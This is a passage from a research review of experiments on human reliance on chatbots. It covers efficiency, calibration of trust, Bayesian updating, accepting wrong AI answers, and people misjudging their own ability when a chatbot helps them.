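Yu and colleagues call much of this use inefficient because the people who chose the chatbot didn't appear to save time or effort. In the first study, completion times didn't differ significantly, and people who used the chatbot reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone (2.11 versus 1.99 on the seven-point scale). In the carryover study, those who chose the chatbot took seven seconds longer and again reported slightly more effort.

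These comparisons can't show how the chatbot affected the people who used it, because those people chose to use it. Suppose half of a group find a task easy and would rate its effort 1.5 without a chatbot, while the other half find it harder and would rate it 3. If the second half use a chatbot that lowers their rating to 2.1, they still report more effort than the non-users. Comparisons of time have the same problem. One participant used the chatbot because they "could not think of a word", and might have taken far longer than average without it.

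The forecasting experiment gives much better evidence of the chatbot's effect, because the researchers decided at random who used it. In that experiment, the chatbot reduced effort by 0.62 points. Yu and colleagues don't give an average for the easy tasks alone, but the chatbot significantly reduced effort on 17 tasks and only 12 tasks were hard, so at least five of the 17 must have been easy.

The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as efficient. In the paper on the smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues argue that time alone is an incomplete measure of what people gain from AI, because a task can take just as long and still feel easier. If that is right, using a chatbot on an easy task isn't wasteful merely because it is slower. If the chatbot takes ten seconds longer but saves half a point of effort, it is the right choice for anyone who would give up more than 20 seconds to save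 a full point. Nobody has measured how many people would. The chatbot group in the forecasting experiment also gave about half as many bad answers, which is another reason to use it.

That defence works for some individuals, but it doesn't show that people chose well overall. The published averages allow a rough check. The forecasting experiment suggests that people in the first study would have rated their effort at about 2.36 if they had all worked alone, and at about 1.74 if they had all used the chatbot. If the researchers had assigned a random 47% of the tasks to the chatbot, the average would have been about 2.07. The actual average was about 2.05, so people who could choose saved some effort compared with always working alone, but hardly more than they would have saved under random assignment.

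This could mean that people were poor at spotting where the chatbot would save them the most effort, or that they cared more about something else, such as time. The check also compares different groups of people, and the forecasting experiment left out bad answers. Still, the result counts against the idea that people carefully used the chatbot where it made the work easiest. If they had cared only about effort, they should have used it far more than they did.

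In other experiments, people have used too little help. Storm (2019) notes in *Thoughts on the Digital Expansion of the Mind* that participants in the Google study often chose not to search when searching would probably have served them better. They gave more accurate answers when they searched.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their moves, and one with a delegate that could move for them. They could ignore the AI on any turn. More players preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but groups earned significantly more only when the delegate was available. Players often changed or ignored suggestions from the adviser that would have produced better trades.

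Players who preferred the adviser were not clearly making a mistake, though. The delegate's offers raised the gains of players who weren't using it by 21.6%, but the evidence that it helped the person using it was weaker. A player might reasonably give up a small and uncertain gain to keep control of their own trades.

### Reasons for choosing the chatbot

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that people have false beliefs about time. In the carryover study, people who thought that working alone was faster were less likely to use the chatbot, and many participants named speed as their reason, whether they used it or worked alone. Two of them may have been right about which was faster for them. One used AI because it would be quicker than writing three sentences, and the other worked alone because they could do the sum in their head "faster than typing a prompt".

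The forecasting experiment gives a reason to doubt that beliefs about time are enough to explain whether people choose to use a chatbot. Participants expected AI to cut the time by more than half and the effort by about a third, yet said they would prefer to do two thirds of the tasks alone. They stated this preference before making the forecasts, so perhaps they hadn't yet thought about time. If they had, they must have cared about something the forecasts didn't cover. Participants in the carryover study mentioned several such things, including distrusting AI, wanting to use their own brain and feeling that using a chatbot was cheating.

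Experience doesn't seem to remove the false beliefs either. In the smaller experiment, people who used AI more often were no better at predicting how much time it would save. Nobody has yet tested most directly whether these beliefs affect chatbot use, by correcting people's beliefs about a chatbot's speed and seeing whether they use it less. In the reminder experiments, training corrected beliefs about memory but had mixed effects on choices.

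People may also use the chatbot to avoid effort. Those who thought a task would take more effort to do alone were more likely to use it, and several participants said they chose it because it was easier. But in the first study, people who enjoy thinking used the chatbot no less than others, though they should have used it less if a dislike of thinking were the main cause. Effort avoidance fits the results on Shaw and Nave's harder problems better. It fits the reminder experiments only loosely, because most choices there followed from people's confidence in their memory, and there was little sign that they gave up points to avoid effort.

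The best evidence for habit is the carryover, because Yu and colleagues assigned people's first method at random. One participant said they chose the chatbot for both tasks because they were "already using the chatbot". Another had needed it to name an Olympic medallist and then used it for the second task because that seemed easier and required little thought. That reason could count as either habit or avoiding effort.

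Curiosity could explain why people used the chatbot when they already knew the answer. One participant found it "more fun" to see what the chatbot would write, and added that using it was quicker and easier. Yu and colleagues sorted such comments into categories but don't report how many people gave each reason, so it is unclear how common curiosity was. People also gave their reasons afterwards, and their accounts may be unreliable. The students in Grinschgl and colleagues' copying experiment described their strategies quite differently even though they had behaved almost identically.

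Participants may also have been careless because nothing depended on their choices. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of stakes. They asked people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them ask an AI for each answer. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, these stakes reduced the average number of questions on which people asked the AI from 5.44 to 4.93. In another, where people saw a reminder of the stakes before every question, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53.

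Stakes therefore reduced AI use by 9% in one experiment and 14% in the other, but people still asked the AI about most questions. This suggests that carelessness is only a small part of the explanation, though ten cents is not much to lose. The film questions were also so hard that most people needed help, whereas nearly everyone can add 27 and 56. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used an AI that got almost all the answers wrong, so relying on it less made people more accurate. On Yu and colleagues' tasks, where the chatbot reduced bad answers, paying people for accuracy could make them use it more.

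Finally, the chat box may have prompted people to use it. It sat directly below the space for the answer, and one participant wrote, "I used AI because it was there." People may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to use it, particularly in the carryover study, where half of those who began with tasks had just used it as instructed. Yu and colleagues never moved or hid the box, so its influence is unknown. The slow iPod in the Google experiments shows that carryover can persist despite some inconvenience, but not how much people would have searched without a device nearby. Many programs now put an AI box next to the user's work, so choices that depend on the box could still be common outside experiments.

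### A design that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a different change to the experiment would alter people's choices.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about time | Show people their own times with and without the chatbot | They stop using it where it slows them down |
| Habit | Assign the first method at random, then equalise what people know about both | The first method still affects later choices |
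| Avoiding effort | Pay people for speed | They give up some money to keep using the chatbot |
| Curiosity | Let people play with the chatbot beforehand | They use it less on tasks they can easily do |
| Low stakes | Pay people for accuracy and speed | They move towards whichever method earns more |
| The chat box | Put the chatbot in another window | Use falls by more than the extra seconds can explain |

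One experiment could make several of these changes by adapting the circle game from the research on reminders. People would first predict how long one set of tasks would take them alone and with the chatbot. They would then choose a method for a second set of similar difficulty, but the program would sometimes randomly overrule them so that the researchers could measure each person's time and accuracy with both methods. The random overruling would also remove the problem of self-selection.

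Paying participants according to their speed would measure how much money they give up to make a task easier. Suppose they lose one cent per second, and using the chatbot takes ten seconds longer than working alone without improving accuracy. Participants who use it because they think it is faster should stop once they have seen their own times. Those who continue are giving up ten cents a task. If they give up more on tiring tasks than on pleasant ones, effort is a good explanation. If they give up the same amount on every task, but only when they started with the chatbot, habit is a better one.

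No published experiment appears to combine all of these features. Marcoccia and colleagues come closest, because they paid people for accuracy and let them decide when to ask the AI, but they didn't pay for speed or compare each person's predictions with their results. Payment would have a drawback, since people who lose a cent every second may rush or think about time more than usual. Researchers could check for this by including an unpaid group that makes the same predictions and choices.

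## Experiments on how well people judge a chatbot's accuracy

The chatbot in Yu and colleagues' experiments seldom gave a bad answer, so time and effort mattered more than errors. On harder tasks, the chance of an error can determine whether delegating is worthwhile, and users have to estimate that chance themselves. They can base their estimate on the chatbot's past performance or on the answer it has just given.

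### Learning from past answers

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do three tasks with an AI assistant: spotting grammar mistakes, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trip plans and 90% of the picture questions. These percentages don't measure any real chatbot; the researchers spaced them widely to make differences in people's beliefs easier to see.

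Each task had ten rounds, making 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, people chose whether to answer the question themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the right answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had worked alone, and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. They could earn a performance bonus of up to £3.

People carried their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy over from one task to the next. If someone's last estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that standard seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, and a system that is good at one thing may well be better than average at others. How much carryover is sensible depends on how strongly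 a chatbot's abilities are correlated, which the researchers had fixed in their script and participants couldn't know.

Some of the link may also come from people who give high ratings to everything. The assistant's actual record is a cleaner test, because the researchers randomised the order of the tasks. That record predicted people's first estimate in the next task, but only when the analysis left out the beliefs they had formed. This would be expected if the record affected later estimates by changing people's beliefs.

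### The Bayesian benchmark

Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared how much people changed their beliefs with the change given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from new evidence. For a success rate, the rule treats the starting belief as an imaginary record and adds the new results to it. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get 8 out of 10 answers right. It then gets 3 of the next 10 right. The combined record is 11 out of 20, so the user should now believe the chatbot is right 55% of the time. A user who moved half as far would put the figure at 67.5%.

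Even after the full update, the user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy is still well above 30%, the success rate in the new answers. The more firmly the user held the starting belief, the higher the estimate stays.

| Starting belief of 80%, held as firmly as a record of | After the full update | After half the update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 5 | 47% | 63% |
| 8 out of 10 | 55% | 67.5% |
| 32 out of 40 | 70% | 75% |

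To find out how firm people's beliefs were, the researchers asked them before each task what they would believe about the assistant's accuracy if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The user who had seen 8 correct answers out of 10 should say about 82% (9 out of 11) if the next answer were right and 73% (8 out of 11) if it were wrong. A smaller gap between the two replies implies a firmer belief.

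By this benchmark, people changed their minds in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The main estimate was 52% of the full update, and analyses that included more of the data gave 47% to 49%. People who adjust so slowly will trust a bad tool for too long and take too long to start using a good one.

The true shortfall may be smaller than measured. Many replies to the hypothetical questions failed basic checks, such as whether a right answer would raise the person's estimate more than a wrong one, so the strictest analysis used only 3,430 changes of belief. Even the replies that passed measure only roughly how firmly people held their beliefs, and random error in a benchmark tends to make people look less responsive to it than they are.

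Participants also had much better evidence than most chatbot users get, because they learned the right answer every time. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its user notices only half of its mistakes, it will appear to be right 95% of the time, and even perfect use of Bayes' rule won't correct that overestimate.

### From belief to delegation

People delegated more often when they thought the assistant was accurate and less often when they were confident in themselves. In an analysis that included both factors, belief in the assistant's accuracy had a somewhat larger effect. For someone who would otherwise delegate half the time, a 10-point increase in that belief raises the rate to about 55%, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowers it to about 46%.

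Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI the "dominant driver" of delegation. Self-confidence had a less consistent effect, and no clear effect in the first round of a task. But in the joint analysis, the estimates are 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence, each with a standard error of about 0.3, so the difference in size could easily be due to chance. The cost-benefit model predicts effects of equal size, because when only accuracy counts, a person should compare their own chance of being right with the assistant's, and a one-point change in either should matter equally.

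The model fits less well in another respect, because people's choices responded only weakly to their beliefs. Someone might delegate half the time when they think they and the assistant are equally likely to be right. If they came to rate the assistant 10 points higher and themselves 10 points lower, they would have good reason to delegate every time, but the estimates imply that they would delegate only about 59% of the time. People may have wanted to do some of the work themselves, as in Wahn and colleagues' tracking experiment. The ratings are also imprecise, since one person's 70 may be another's 80, which would make the link between beliefs and choices look weaker than it is.

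### Judging an answer by its explanation

A chatbot's track record is less useful for a question unlike any the user has asked before, so users also look for signs of reliability in the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge accuracy from these signs. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw those probabilities.

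People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC, which measures this ability on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.59 and 0.60 for the three models. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions.

The gap matters when a user has time to check only some answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user can check 20. Checking at random would find 2 of the errors on average. If confidence ratings follow normal distributions, checking the 20 answers that a typical participant doubted most would find about 3, and checking the 20 with the lowest internal confidence would find about 5.

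Steyvers and colleagues also found that people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Some of this overconfidence probably comes from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right couldn't have known that these questions would be so hard for it. People's poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is more informative, because it concerns which answers within the set they trusted.

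In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations, which had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, made people more confident than short ones of about 34 words, and short ones made people more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which is no real difference.

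People rated answers lower when the explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's ratings were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a new analysis of old ratings, so it doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

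Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate even when the wording matched. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which answers to doubt would have helped them more if they could have looked up the correct answers.

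Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it give bad reasons for doubt. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to express uncertainty, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions.

All three models are now old, but current ones still give many wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Kelly and colleagues examined a sample of wrong replies to *Humanity's First Exam* and found hedges or alternative answers in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. They didn't look for hedges in right answers, so it is unclear whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

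### Generalising from one answer to another

People also use a chatbot's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. Vafa and colleagues studied these predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). In one small comparison, participants saw how a person or a language model had answered a question in chemistry or logic, then predicted whether the same person or model would get another question right. Their predictions were more accurate for people than for models. When participants expected a right answer, people were right more often than models were.

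This makes sense if people assume a chatbot's abilities go together the way a person's do. Someone who can solve a hard chemistry problem can usually solve an easy one. The models in that comparison are out of date, but later work has found related problems. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines requests in which programmers assume an assistant can do something it can't. It also describes earlier research in which players who judged an AI agent's abilities more accurately won more games. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people used a chatbot to recreate a target image, rating their chances beforehand and their success afterwards. Their evaluations reflected their expectations more than the chatbot's performance.

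Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that it is still risky to predict a model's accuracy from people's. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do best on the ones that people found hardest (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but were among the tasks on which models were least accurate. The pattern may not hold outside a test designed to make models fail, but it means that users can't safely assume a chatbot will succeed at something just because they find it easy.

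Even the best models averaged only 86% when they had to get four close variants of a question right four times each. Models that failed one variant failed the others less often than one would expect if they lacked the skill all four require. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the sets with any failure, the model had trouble with only one variant and got the other three right on all six tries.

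Errors tended to recur on the same question. The best models scored roughly 97% on a single try. If each try had been independent, a model with that score would have got all 16 right about 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because the errors fell on relatively few questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, so asking again wouldn't have produced a right answer. Asking a different model isn't a fully independent check. In one set of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and had little trouble with the other three.

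This complicates the Bayesian benchmark. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, every answer in a task was equally good evidence about a single success rate. But a real chatbot's mistake on one question may reveal very little about how it will do on the next. Someone who hardly changes their opinion of a chatbot after seeing it miscount some mugs may be learning too slowly, or may be right to treat the mistake as weak evidence about its other answers.

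### Accepting wrong answers

Misjudging a chatbot's accuracy does the most harm when people accept its errors. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, by which they mean using the tool while still thinking about the problem.

They tested the idea with the reasoning problems described in the previous section. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer the rest of the time, with a short justification in both cases.

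When participants consulted the chatbot, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They got 71% of the problems right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People without a chatbot got 46% right.

The 80% rate at which people accepted wrong answers overstates how often the chatbot caused errors, because many people would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of the problems where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the problems where they didn't consult it, it caused about 27 additional errors per 100 of these consultations. That is still a lot, but it is about a third of the acceptance rate.

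Shaw and Nave also infer how much people thought from whether those people accepted an error. When the chatbot was wrong, the researchers count accepting its answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the problem as offloading. By this measure, people surrendered in 73% of the cases where the chatbot was wrong, across the three experiments. But someone who worked through the problem and made the tempting mistake would also count as surrendering. And when the chatbot was right, someone who checked its answer carefully would look the same as someone who didn't check at all.

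Access to the chatbot slightly improved people's accuracy overall, despite all its wrong answers. Averaged across the two kinds of problem, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, compared with 46% for people without it. The chatbot was right half the time, so someone who accepted all its answers would have done no worse on average than people without it. Someone who accepted only its correct answers could have done much better.

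In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants a reason to be more selective. These people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the chatbot's right answers | 88% | 92% |
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20% | 42% |
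| Right answers without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |

People who received payment and feedback rejected twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, so they weren't just more suspicious of every answer. They also did far better on the one problem they had to solve without the chatbot. This suggests that they were thinking harder in general, not only paying more attention to the chatbot's reliability. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

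Even so, they accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. They accepted 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75% for people with no time limit, so haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people accept wrong answers. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

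### When not checking is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a person may be right to defer to a system that is usually better than they are. Checking also becomes less worthwhile as chatbots improve, because users have to check more answers to find each error. The figures in the table are based on checks that take 15 seconds and catch every error.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Answers checked per error found | Checking time per error found |
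|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 30 seconds |
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2% | 50 | 12.5 minutes |

If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and an error would lose the user only five minutes, checking its answers isn't worthwhile. A user who doesn't check will occasionally accept a wrong answer, and would look careless to anyone who saw only those occasions. Shaw and Nave's experiments partly have this problem, because they gave people an unusually inaccurate chatbot without telling them it was inaccurate.

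Suppose a participant believes that chatbots are right 95% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen 19 correct answers out of 20. They then consult this chatbot on four problems and learn that it got two wrong. By Bayes' rule, they should now estimate its accuracy at 87.5% (21 out of 24), which is still far too high. Participants in the first experiment received no feedback, so they had no reason to revise their estimates unless they spotted a mistake themselves.

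The defence is weaker for these problems because they are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is wrong. Suppose such a check takes 10 seconds and always leads to the right answer. A participant who is paid 20 cents per right answer and thinks the chatbot is wrong 12.5% of the time would expect to gain 2.5 cents per check, or $9 an hour, before counting the lottery, and might reasonably not bother. A participant who knew it was wrong half the time would expect to gain 10 cents per check, or $36 an hour, and should check every answer.

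A user also needs to consider whether one error would spoil the whole task. If a chatbot suggests 16 restaurants and one has closed, the other 15 are still useful, but if it fills in 16 figures on a tax form, one error can spoil the form. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by only 6.6 percentage points on single tries (97.8% to 91.2%), but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right (92.4% to 63.0%). A few points of that larger gap came from questions that Opus refused to answer, which a user would notice. The rest came mostly from wrong answers, and a user who had tried each model on only a few questions could easily have thought them equally reliable.

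## Experiments on how well people judge their own ability when a chatbot helps

To decide whether to delegate a task to a chatbot, users need to know how well they would do alone, even if they know exactly how reliable the chatbot is. A chatbot that would bring someone's score to 80% (their assisted performance) is well worth using if they would get 60% without it (their unaided ability), but may not be if they would get 78%. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that people's confidence in themselves may affect their reliance on AI more than their confidence in the AI does, though Biswas and colleagues found effects of similar size.

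People who use a chatbot regularly have trouble judging their unaided ability because they mostly see the results of working with it. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of a user's questions correctly, and the user accepts its answers to nine questions out of ten and answers the tenth alone. A user who would get 40% right alone will have a joint score of 76%, and one who would get 80% right alone will have a joint score of 80%. Over 50 questions, that is a difference of only two correct answers, which could easily be luck. Someone who pastes each question straight into the chatbot also never gets stuck, so they miss the most obvious sign that a problem is too hard for them.

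### Reasoning problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, appeared beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. They estimated their scores before and after the test.

| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score out of 20 |
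|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (other people) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

The average score of 9.45 comes from 3,543 people who did the same problems unaided in an earlier study. The ChatGPT users scored about 3.5 points higher than this group, but they also overestimated their own score by about 3.5 points, thinking they had made 3.5 mistakes when they had made seven. The abstract gives the gain as three points and the overestimate as four.

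An error of that size can lead people to check too little. If a check takes 30 seconds and catches any mistake, it is worthwhile here when a mistake would lose the user more than about 86 seconds. Someone who expects only 3.5 mistakes would think a check worthwhile only when a mistake would lose them more than about 171 seconds.

This first experiment had no unaided group of its own, and participants had little reason to estimate carefully. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment that addressed both problems. The researchers divided 452 people into a group with AI and a group without, and promised a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their score. The AI group still scored higher and overestimated its results.

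People overestimate themselves on these problems without AI as well, but ChatGPT seems to have added to the overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the two samples in the first experiment and found about twice as much bias in the ChatGPT group. The model's estimates imply that someone with the average score in each sample would overestimate their score by about 1.3 points without AI and 2.9 with it.

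### Whose accuracy people misjudged

Participants may have misjudged their own scores mostly because they misjudged ChatGPT's. Fernandes and colleagues classified 59% of participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT without questioning its answers. Someone who accepts every answer gets ChatGPT's score, so estimating their own score means estimating ChatGPT's. After the test, participants estimated on average that ChatGPT would have got 17.74 problems right alone, about four more than it did. These estimates varied so widely that some participants must have entered numbers above 20, but the averages were similar (17.7 and 18.0) in two of the four score groups, where estimates varied much less.

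People also don't seem to have taken credit for ChatGPT's work. Their estimate of what they could do alone hardly changed, going from 11.64 to 11.61. They thought that ChatGPT would have done better without them, and on average they were right.

A similar explanation fits Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that participants admitted ignorance 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it, and concludes that merely having AI available stops people from recognising what they don't know. But the participants who had AI asked it about more than five of the six questions, so they usually had an answer in front of them. Someone can know that they don't remember the colour of a team's uniform and still give the AI's answer because they trust it.

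Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the three parts of their questionnaire, only technical understanding correlated significantly with overestimation, at 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. The correlations for critical appraisal (0.10) and practical application (0.05) could be due to chance. People also rated their own knowledge, so the link may only mean that people who rate themselves highly on one thing do so on others. The safer conclusion is that knowing about AI didn't help people judge their scores.

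Without AI, people with low scores tend to overestimate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. In the raw averages, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by more than the highest-scoring group, by 4.5 points compared with 1.7. But someone who scores 16 out of 20 can't overestimate by more than four points, and when the researchers used a statistical model that allowed for such limits, they found no sign of the effect. This may be another consequence of the scores being joint results of the person and ChatGPT. If most of the answers are ChatGPT's, a low score is weak evidence of the person's skill, so there is less reason to expect low scorers to judge themselves worse.

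### Handing over memory and judgement

Overconfidence is not the only possible result of AI help. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, asked people to make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgement. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who worked unaided. Those who handed over judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident. (The same paper also appears as *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, so the two titles don't count as separate evidence.)

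People who handed over more work may have become underconfident because their accuracy rose more than their confidence. As an invented example, suppose someone working alone is right 60% of the time and expects to be. If help with judgement raises their accuracy to 65% and their confidence to 75%, they become overconfident. If help with both raises their accuracy to 85% and their confidence to the same 75%, they become underconfident. The paper's title suggests that something similar happened.

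By the same reasoning, the overconfidence in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment may not last as chatbots improve. GPT-4o got 68% of the problems right. If people using a newer model scored 19 out of 20 and still expected 16.5, they would be underconfident.

### What people think they know after outside help

The experiments with ChatGPT and diagnostic decisions mainly measured confidence in assisted performance, while older research on web searches comes closer to measuring what people think they can do alone. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments in which searching online led people to mistake information on the internet for their own knowledge. People who had looked up explanations expected to give better answers to unrelated questions than people who hadn't. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for time spent and content read, and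 it appeared even when a search found nothing, so it can't be explained simply by people noticing that they had learned something.

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments that replicated the basic finding that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching.

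Fisher and Daniel Oppenheimer extended this work to other kinds of help in *Harder Than You Think* (2021). In eight experiments on memory and problem solving with 2,440 people, they studied when people fail to notice how much they rely on help. People judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose it. A delay probably gives them time to find out what they can do alone. If so, opening a chatbot after getting stuck should distort people's self-assessment less than seeing an AI suggestion while they are still typing.

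It is unclear whether chatbots inflate people's sense of their own knowledge as web searches do. Dolan (2026) reports in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* that people who read AI summaries felt less ownership of what they had learned than people who searched the web. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people came to believe less in their own ability and trust the language model more as they wrote with it. Perhaps a chatbot's paragraph is easier to see as someone else's work than a fact people found by choosing search terms and reading pages.

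*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) proposes that people using AI judge themselves by the quality of what they produce, so their self-assessment rises with their output even when their understanding doesn't. One experiment that Koch describes gives this some support, since people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed and stayed high after the AI was gone. But Koch treats an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues as the central evidence, and participants in that experiment raised only their estimate of the joint score. If self-assessment means what people think they can do alone, this result counts against the proposal.

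### Predictions for a test without AI

The best way to test whether a chatbot inflates people's view of their unaided ability is to have them predict how they will score without it and then take the test. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did this with 704 people in *Designing Against Deskilling*. Participants practised ten fraction problems, most of them with a chatbot available, and then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without AI.

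Every group underestimated how many problems it would solve. People who had practised without AI solved an average of 0.93 more problems than they had predicted, and people who had practised with it solved 0.53 more. The chatbot users were slightly less underconfident, which is consistent with help inflating self-assessment, but the difference could be due to chance.

This was a mild test of a chatbot's effect. The chatbot gave only guidance unless someone asked for the full answer, and people who had it without added feedback or rewards asked for the full answer on just 18% of the problems. Almost a third of them never used the chatbot. Everyone also saw the correct solution after each problem, which gave them good evidence about their own work. A person who delegates nearly everything and never sees a correct solution has much less evidence of how well they are doing.

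A single session also cannot show what happens over months. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues predict that users' confidence will rise gradually over many conversations, with no clear moment when they would notice. They suggest that people's ability to monitor themselves is suited to settings where disagreement and correction are easier to see. There are no data yet to support this theory, although some learners have failed to notice that practising with a chatbot left them less skilled.

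### Whether the reminder and chatbot results conflict

People tend to underrate their memory and offload too much to reminders, but they often overrate their performance when they use a chatbot, and may therefore delegate too little. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on logical reasoning with 249 people, those who overrated their own competence relied too little on an AI's advice. The researchers also suspected that a tutorial designed to correct people's self-assessments had led some participants to think they were better than the AI.

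But the reminder experiments measured people's beliefs about their unaided ability, while Fernandes and colleagues' main finding is about assisted performance. People who overrate their assisted performance should delegate more, because the chatbot looks more useful to them.

| Mistake | Expected effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underrating unaided ability | Too much delegation | Reminder experiments; Maier and colleagues |
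| Overrating unaided ability | Too little delegation | *Knowing About Knowing* |
| Overrating assisted performance | Too much delegation | Fernandes and colleagues |
| Underrating assisted performance | Too little delegation | Cheatle and Banks, help with memory and judgement |

Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study estimated both quantities, which allows a rough test. After the problems, they thought ChatGPT had added 4.9 points to their score. Judging by the earlier sample, it had added about 3.5. They overrated their assisted score by 3.5 points but seem to have overrated their unaided ability by about 2.2, so much of the error cancelled out and they overestimated ChatGPT's benefit by 1.4 points. If each right answer were worth two minutes to them, they would accept up to 9.8 extra minutes to use ChatGPT on the 20 problems, when they should accept only about 7.1.

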